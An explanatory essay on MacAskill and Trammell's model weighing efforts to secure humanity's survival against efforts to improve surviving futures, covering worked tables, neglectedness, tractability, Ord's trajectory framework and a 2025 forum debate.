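If people today can have lasting effects both by making catastrophe less likely and by making futures without catastrophe somewhat better, they still have to decide how much effort each deserves. MacAskill compares the two with a simple model, which he and the economist Philip Trammell set out most fully in a supplement to his 2025 essays.

### Two numbers and their product

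The SF model, as they call it, estimates the value of the future as

V = S × F

S, for Surviving, is the probability that humanity avoids a future of almost no value this century. F, for Flourishing, is the expected value of the future if humanity avoids this, on a scale where extinction is 0 and a best feasible future is 1.

MacAskill thinks S is above 0.8 and F is below 0.1. With exactly those figures, the future is worth 0.08. Removing all risk would raise it to 0.10, a gain of 0.02. Making every surviving future as good as a best feasible one would raise it to 0.80, a gain of 0.72, or 36 times as much. Raising F from 0.10 to 0.125 would do as much good as removing all risk.

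The ratio of the two gains is

S(1 − F) / ((1 − S)F)

It is above 1 whenever S is larger than F, so there is more to gain from whichever number is further from 1.

| S | F | Gain from removing all risk | Gain from perfecting surviving futures | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.98 | 9,801 |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.72 | 36 |
| 0.65 | 0.5 | 0.175 | 0.325 | 1.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.25 |

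MacAskill and Trammell consider ratios from 1.9 to 9,801 reasonable, and their own guess is around 100. Someone who expects most survivors to do well but thinks catastrophe is as likely as not falls in the last row, where securing survival has four times as much room for gain as improving futures.

The right value of F depends on what surviving societies would be like. The next table keeps S at 0.8 and takes F from cases worked through earlier. In the rows with five factors, a future at the 99.9th percentile counts as 1.

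| Assumption about surviving futures | F | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Value has a low ceiling, and nearly all survivors come close to it | 0.99 | 0.04 |
| Value is the geometric mean of five independent factors | 0.47 | 4.6 |
| A fifth of survivors adopt a very reliable process of reflection, and the rest leave things to chance | 0.20 | 16 |
| Value is the product of five independent factors | 0.07 | 57 |

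Anyone who accepts a low ceiling, or expects nearly all societies to converge on the best future, should therefore see far more room for gain in survival. On the other assumptions in the table, F has about 5 to 60 times as much room for gain as survival.

### What the ratio leaves out

A useful comparison has to be between changes that take similar effort, because nobody can perfect every surviving future and a given effort may achieve little even where there is much room for improvement. The result depends heavily on which changes count as similar. The table uses S = 0.8 and F = 0.1.

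| Change made to each number | Gain through S | Gain through F | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise it by 1% of its present level | 0.0008 | 0.0008 | 1 |
| Raise it by one percentage point | 0.001 | 0.008 | 8 |
| Close 1% of the gap between it and 1 | 0.0002 | 0.0072 | 36 |

Because V is the product of S and F, raising S or F by the same proportion adds the same value. MacAskill and Trammell prefer to compare closing the same fraction of each gap, because they treat the gaps as problems and ask how much good it would do to solve the same share of each. But closing 1% of the gap in S means raising S from 0.8 to 0.802, whereas closing 1% of the gap in F means raising F from 0.1 to 0.109, which makes everything after this century 9% better in expectation. Few people would expect these two changes to take similar effort.

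The value of F also depends on which future the scale sets at 1. In the earlier example of 10,000 equal groups, each with a 10% chance of using its resources in the best way, surviving futures achieve about 0.10 of the greatest possible value. If that maximum is set at 1, F is 0.1, and perfecting surviving futures offers 36 times the gain of removing all risk. A best feasible future, defined as one at the 99.99th percentile, achieves only about 0.11 of the maximum. If that future is set at 1 instead, F is 0.9 for the same surviving futures, and removing all risk offers more than twice the gain of perfecting them.

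The border between S and F raises a similar problem. MacAskill and Trammell count a future as near zero if its value is within 0.1 percentage points of zero. On a linear view, a wonderful society that stayed in the solar system would fall well inside that range. Suppose that 20% of futures end in extinction, 72% lock in a pleasant society worth 0.0001 by 2100, and 8% lock in a future worth 1. If S is the chance of avoiding extinction, S is 0.8 and F is about 0.1. Under MacAskill and Trammell's definition, the pleasant societies count as failures to survive, so S is 0.08 and F is 1. The futures are the same, but all the room for gain is now in S. MacAskill and Trammell accept that their division has problems, such as counting some AI takeovers and human coups as failures to survive and others as a lower F, but they couldn't find a better one.

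Aliens would lower F further. Suppose aliens would use half of the resources humanity could have used, would split them equally with humanity if the two met, and would use them as well as humanity would on average. Part of what humanity achieved would then only replace what aliens would have achieved. Subtracting that part from the value of both the average future and the best one lowers F from 0.10 to about 0.077.

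### Neglectedness

An extra person or dollar usually achieves more on a problem that few people work on. MacAskill and Trammell guess that work on improving futures is 10 to 100 times as neglected as work on securing survival. Most people don't want to die, so they have a strong latent interest in survival. The US government values reductions in its citizens' risk of death at about $10 million per life saved. By that measure, cutting the risk of a catastrophe that kills everyone in the country by a tenth of a percentage point is worth about $10,000 to each person, or more than $3 trillion in all. MacAskill and Trammell don't expect the country to spend that much, but they do expect concern to grow as the dangers become more obvious. They see no comparable demand for, say, putting the resources of other star systems to good use.

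The $3 trillion is only a rough indication. Agencies use the $10 million figure to compare safety measures that each remove a small risk, so it may be a poor guide to what people would pay to avoid extinction. One could also object that nearly every political movement is trying to make the future better, but MacAskill and Trammell point out that a popular cause can contain neglected problems. Many people oppose autocracy, for example, but very few work on preventing military coups that use AI.

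### Tractability

MacAskill calls tractability "the strongest argument against the better futures perspective" and says it is why he isn't confident that improving futures deserves priority over securing survival. He and Trammell guess that work on improving futures is 10 to 100 times less tractable than work on survival.

The demand for survival makes S less neglected, but it also makes S easier to work on, because warning people about a danger to their lives is easier than persuading them to care about something new. People would actively oppose some improvements. They might refuse to give AI systems any welfare rights, for instance, because they would have to give something up.

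A single company, foundation or country can do a lot about survival alone. It can stockpile protective equipment, build bunkers, develop lamps that sterilise the air, or pay for research on making AI systems do what people intend. The obvious measures on AI rights or the division of space, by contrast, need regulation, often international. Some of these issues will arise only after AI has begun to speed up research dramatically. Far more intellectual labour will then be available to deal with them, and work done now may turn out to be irrelevant. New fields also take years to develop, so MacAskill and Trammell think the most neglected work on these issues looks better if AGI is at least three years away.

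On the other side, they point to AI safety. In its early days they were very sceptical that anyone could make progress, and there was almost nowhere to work or donate. Since then, foundational research and new organisations have turned it into an established field. But the field may not have reduced the risk it studies, and they chose this example knowing the field had grown, when many speculative fields don't.

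They also argue that problems rarely differ enormously in tractability. They assume logarithmic returns, meaning that each doubling of effort solves the same share of a problem. If a doubling normally solves 10%, a problem ten times as tractable is almost solved after one doubling. A problem a tenth as tractable needs ten doublings, or about a thousand times the effort, for 10% progress. People usually have no plan for solving problems much harder than that, such as time travel.

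As an example that combines these guesses, suppose the world spends 100 units on survival and 1 on improving survivors' futures, and someone has 100 more to give. Giving it all to survival would double the effort there and solve 10% of the problem. Giving it all to improving survivors' futures would multiply the effort there by 101, which is about 6.7 doublings.

| S and F | Gain from spending on survival | Gain from spending on F, if it is 10 times less tractable | Gain from spending on F, if it is 100 times less tractable |
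|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.1 | 0.002 | 0.048 | 0.0048 |
| 0.5 and 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.0067 | 0.0007 |

With MacAskill's values of S and F, spending on flourishing does more good than spending on survival even under the pessimistic estimate of tractability, but with the other values, spending on survival does more good even under the optimistic estimate. The calculation depends on returns staying logarithmic as a tiny field grows a hundredfold, which is doubtful if the field lacks good projects or people to run them.

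MacAskill and Trammell's estimates would support a much stronger conclusion than the one they draw. If F has 100 times the scale, and neglectedness and tractability roughly cancel out, F is the better investment by a factor of 10 to 1,000. They conclude only that F is "at least in the same ballpark of priority" as survival, presumably because they don't trust the guesses much. They recommend a mix of work on both, and say personal fit will often decide which one an individual should choose.

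### Which worlds get saved

Trammell argued in a 2018 essay, *Which World Gets Saved*, that a world that needs saving is probably not an average world. If someone prevents a catastrophe, this is evidence that the world was dangerous, and dangerous worlds may also be badly run in other ways.

In the supplement's example, the world is equally likely to be well run or badly run. In a well-run world, F is 0.19 and the risk of catastrophe is 2%. In a badly run world, F is 0.01 and the risk is 38%. The average risk is 20% and the average F is 0.10, as in MacAskill's main example. Now suppose that someone prevents a catastrophe:

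1. The chance that the world is well run and faces a catastrophe is 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.01.
2. The chance that it is badly run and faces one is 0.5 × 0.38 = 0.19.
3. So there is a 95% chance that the world they saved is badly run.
4. The expected value of its future is 0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.19 = 0.019, about a fifth of the average.

Removing all risk from both kinds of world would therefore add only 0.0038, compared with 0.02 in the simple model. Perfecting the futures that survive would add about 0.70, so the ratio of this gain to the first rises from 36 to about 185.

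The correlation could also run the other way. If very capable AI takes little computation to build, an AI takeover is more likely, because dangerous abilities arrive faster. But each unit of computation might then also support more value, so the worlds at greatest risk would have the most valuable futures. Swapping the two values of F in the example gives a saved world a future worth 0.181, almost twice the average. MacAskill and Trammell find the pessimistic correlation more convincing but call the matter debatable. Which worlds are saved also depends on the kind of action. A safety measure that works only where governments are competent would mostly save well-run worlds, even though fewer of them need it.

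A world saved from one catastrophe may also face others. If the risk of catastrophe were 20% in every century, a civilisation that survived this century would last only about four more on average. The SF model leaves out this later risk by assuming that present actions don't affect the chance of surviving later centuries. Under that assumption, later risk reduces the gains from S and F equally, so their ratio doesn't change. But a world that has just needed saving probably faces higher risks than most, which lowers the value of saving it.

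### Quality and duration

Another model separates how good the future is from how long it lasts. In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord (2023) draws the future as a curve of its value at each moment. The total value of the future is the area under the curve, which equals the average value multiplied by the duration. The value of an action is the area between the curve with the action and the curve without it.

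*Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* describes four ways to change humanity's trajectory other than reducing existential risk. An advancement brings all later progress forward by a fixed amount of time. A speed-up makes progress permanently faster. A gain adds a constant amount to the value of every moment, and an enhancement multiplies that value by a constant factor.

Suppose there is an 80% chance of a future that lasts a million years with an average value of 10 units a year. The table shows the expected benefit of four changes, and how those benefits change if the future is ten times as long or ten times as good.

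| Change | Original future | Ten times as long | Ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advancement of one year | 8 | 8 | 80 |
| Gain of 0.1 units in every year | 80,000 | 800,000 | 80,000 |
| Enhancement of 1% | 80,000 | 800,000 | 800,000 |
| Chance of survival raised from 80% to 80.8% | 80,000 | 800,000 | 800,000 |

Ord concludes that speed-ups, enhancements and reductions in existential risk have a serious advantage, because their value grows with both the duration and the average value of the future. The last two rows are identical, so a 1% enhancement is worth exactly as much as a 1% proportional rise in the chance of survival. As in the SF model, then, neither goal has priority in principle, and a vast future magnifies the value of both.

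In a forum discussion of the model, MacAskill argued that duration probably comes close to having two peaks, because civilisation is likely either to end within about a thousand years or to last for billions. Average value, he argued, could lie anywhere between the best possible and the worst. He therefore thought that considering only drastic changes made sense for duration but not for average value. On this account, something like Dichotomy holds for how long the future lasts but not for how good it is. In reply, Ord accepted that vastly negative futures are a real limitation of his framework, since what happens after a catastrophe may then still matter a great deal.

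### The debate of March 2025

From 17 to 23 March 2025, the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people who try to do as much good as they can, held a public debate on this choice. Voters marked how strongly they agreed or disagreed that, for one more talented person or funder looking for a cause, "it is better to work on reducing the chance of our extinction" than on "increasing the value of futures where we survive". The forum also held a written symposium with MacAskill, the philosopher Andreas Mogensen, the grantmaker Tyler John, the independent researcher Michael St Jules and Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a global moratorium on advanced AI.

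*Announcing*, the organiser's invitation, defined "our" extinction as the extinction of all intelligent life originating on Earth, including digital minds. Preventing permanent dictatorship or futures full of suffering counted as improving futures, not as preventing extinction. If AI systems killed everyone but went on to live good lives, that would not count as extinction. The organiser later suggested that a takeover by AI systems without consciousness or moral value should count. One participant objected that people who reject objective moral facts might never agree on which cases counted as extinction.

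These definitions strongly affected the answers. In *Discussion Thread*, where people explained their votes, one person put the risk of extinction in this sense at about 1% this century, partly because AI systems could be so hard to destroy. Another thought extinction was more likely than not within five years unless people intervened. A third thought the risk from AI deserved the most attention but voted against the statement because they thought most AI catastrophes would leave some intelligent life in existence.

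In the SF model, if S is the probability of avoiding extinction and F is 0.1, a 1% risk of extinction means that the most that could be gained by raising F is 891 times the most that could be gained by raising S. At a 50% risk, the ratio is still 9. So even people who think extinction is that likely need a further reason to prefer work on survival, either that F is much higher than MacAskill thinks or that people can do little to raise it.

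Many voters gave the second reason. One asked for examples of future-focused work from 20 years ago that still mattered, and argued that political and economic upheavals could make today's efforts meaningless within 10 to 20 years. Another was optimistic about the best ideas for improving the future but expected most of the work people actually did to be confused. A third agreed that going from 98% to 99% of the possible value is worth as much as going from nothing to 1%, but thought extinction might be the only event whose effects last. EA Forum's *Existential Choices Debate Week* (2025) lists a post by David Manheim whose title is a question about whether increasing the value of futures is tractable.

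Another voter put survival first, arguing that new technologies are most likely to cause extinction in their early years and that humanity will have more time to improve the future if it survives that period. The same voter acknowledged that this argument is weaker for superintelligent AI, which may settle which values prevail in the same years when it could cause extinction, leaving no later period for improvement.

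Some people rejected the choice between improving futures and securing survival. *jackva's quick takes* argued that few actions predictably favor one over the other, and that publicly trading extinction off against other goals alienates potential allies. A commenter on the invitation compared AI takeover to a serious car crash, which is bad both because you may die and because your life may be much worse if you survive. Preventing takeover raises both S and F, so someone working on it doesn't need to know which matters more.

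### What rival powers could agree on

Avoiding extinction can also attract a broad political coalition, because it fits most moral views and nearly everyone's self-interest. Rival governments could agree not to release a weapon that would kill them both, but they could hardly agree on whose values should shape the future. One voter worried that much work on improving the future was zero-sum, because if utilitarians secure 5% more of the universe for their aims, everyone else gets 5% less. Another argued that seeking influence where few people are competing for it amounts to defecting against other value systems.

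The objection applies to attempts to favour particular values, but some improvements don't require rivals to share values. Suppose two powers each have an even chance of winning control of everything, and each values its share at the square root of its size. The contest is worth 0.5 to each and an equal split is worth about 0.71, so both should prefer to share. If each valued its share in proportion to its size, the contest and the split would be worth the same, and their only reason to share would be to avoid the harm and danger of the contest. Either side may also lose interest once it expects to win, so they should make such an agreement while the outcome is still uncertain.

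### If surviving futures could be bad

The SF model assumes that F is positive. If F is negative, a higher chance of survival lowers the expected value of the future, while improving F still raises it. With S at 0.8 and F at −0.05, the expected value is −0.04. Raising S to 0.9 lowers it to −0.045, while raising F by 0.01 instead increases it to −0.032.

Several voters thought F was or might be negative. They pointed to factory farming, the suffering of wild animals, and digital minds that people might treat as they now treat livestock. One argued that, from a battery hen's perspective, it would have been better if its ancestors had lost their place in nature before people domesticated them. Others expected F to be positive because advanced AI might solve many of the world's problems and help replace animal farming. One voter argued that a civilisation that can spread to the stars should find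 it little harder to spread happiness too, but called the historical record ambiguous.

Trammell's argument makes the sign of F harder to judge, because F can be positive on average but negative in the worlds that need saving. In the example of well-run and badly run worlds, suppose F is 0.25 in the well-run world and −0.05 in the badly run one. The average is still 0.10. But a saved world has a 95% chance of being badly run, so its future has an expected value of −0.035, and preventing the catastrophe makes the long-term future worse in expectation.

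One reply is that survivors can decide later, when they know more, whether and how to continue. According to the title of a post that *Announcing* recommends, this argument doesn't work when it is most needed. A society cruel or indifferent enough to fill the future with suffering is the least likely to choose to stop.

Doubts about F don't justify aiming for extinction. Extinction would kill everyone now alive, which is terrible on almost any moral view, and one pessimist in the debate refused to work towards it because that would mean breaking good rules, such as those against lying and killing. The doubts do favour work to raise F, since a higher F is better whether F is positive or negative. MacAskill takes the risk of astronomical suffering seriously, but he thinks it is hard to reduce, and he expects people to miss opportunities to create good things more often than they create terrible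 ones. He therefore suspects that work on making good futures better should usually come first.

### Aiming for the best or improving the likely

In April 2026, Moorhouse answered questions about the essays on the same forum. One participant compared society to a ship drifting through better and worse waters. He asked why it should steer for one narrow island when people could reliably reach better waters nearby, since the essays suggest that a near-best future is unlikely. He cited the philosopher Gerald Gaus, who pointed out that the nearest improvement can lie in the opposite direction from the ideal.

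Whether a modest reform is better than a bolder plan depends on the bolder plan's chance of success. Suppose F is 0.10 and the reform would certainly raise it to 0.12, while the bolder plan would lead to a future worth 1 if it succeeds and 0.08 if it fails. With a 3% chance of success, the bolder plan has an expected value of about 0.108, so the reform is better. With a 5% chance, its expected value is 0.126, so the bolder plan is better.

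Moorhouse agreed that nobody should simply maximise the chance of a great future, because that might mean handing all power to a few people and hoping they choose well. He presented aiming for great futures as a rule of thumb for finding actions with high expected value, much as others present Maxipok. He hoped the two approaches would lead to similar recommendations in practice, since concentrated power looks bad under both.

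### What people could do now

The 2026 paper by Forethought proposes two ways to act on this view. The first is to delay lock-in. Governments could write treaties on space resources or digital rights that expire unless renewed, temporarily ban claiming or settling territory in space, and slow the development of AGI, for example by agreeing to limit developers' computing power. The second is to improve whatever gets locked in. People could press for shared control of the institutions that govern AGI, encourage moral reflection and debate before lock-in, perhaps with the help of AI, and try to ensure that humble and responsible people design permanent institutions.

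The best time to delay is also in dispute. In the 2026 discussion, one participant argued for pausing AI development immediately, because the early stages of the transition offer chances to improve the future that will not return, and because a first pause could make a second one easier. Another thought a pause might do ten times as much good once AI systems were capable enough to help with the problems. The first replied that AI may learn philosophy and long-term strategy more slowly than mathematics or programming, because philosophy and strategy provide little quick feedback to train on. By the time of a late pause, AI systems might then be very persuasive but unable to reason well about values.

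MacAskill and Trammell suggest starting with small versions of larger problems. Governments will soon decide who may mine asteroids, and those rules could set precedents for other star systems. Developers already choose the values of today's AI systems. The long-term aim would be to give a superintelligent system values good enough that it would create a good future even if people lost control of it.

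To decide which issues deserve attention, Forethought suggests looking for "grand challenges", which are developments that could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%. With S at 0.8 and F at 0.1, raising S to 0.8008 or F to 0.1001 would meet this threshold, so the test applies equally to survival and quality. The decision in *Strong World Government* would pass easily, because a permanent 5% loss is fifty times the threshold even though it isn't a catastrophe. The test measures what is at stake, but not how much anyone can do about it. Reasonable people also put F anywhere from 0.01 to above 0.5, so nobody could detect a 0.1% change by comparing overall forecasts. The case for each grand challenge therefore has to rest on a specific account of what would become permanent, and why.

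MacAskill's goal is viatopia, a state in which society can guide itself towards near-best outcomes, whatever they turn out to be. He thinks people should assume they have almost no idea what the best futures look like, and that committing to a particular vision now would be a great mistake. A viatopia would have a very low existential risk, which raises S, and would keep many possible futures open and make major decisions thoughtfully, which raises F. These aims can conflict. A powerful global authority might be the surest way to lower existential risk but also close off alternatives the fastest, so anyone designing a viatopia would have to decide how much of one aim to give up for the other.
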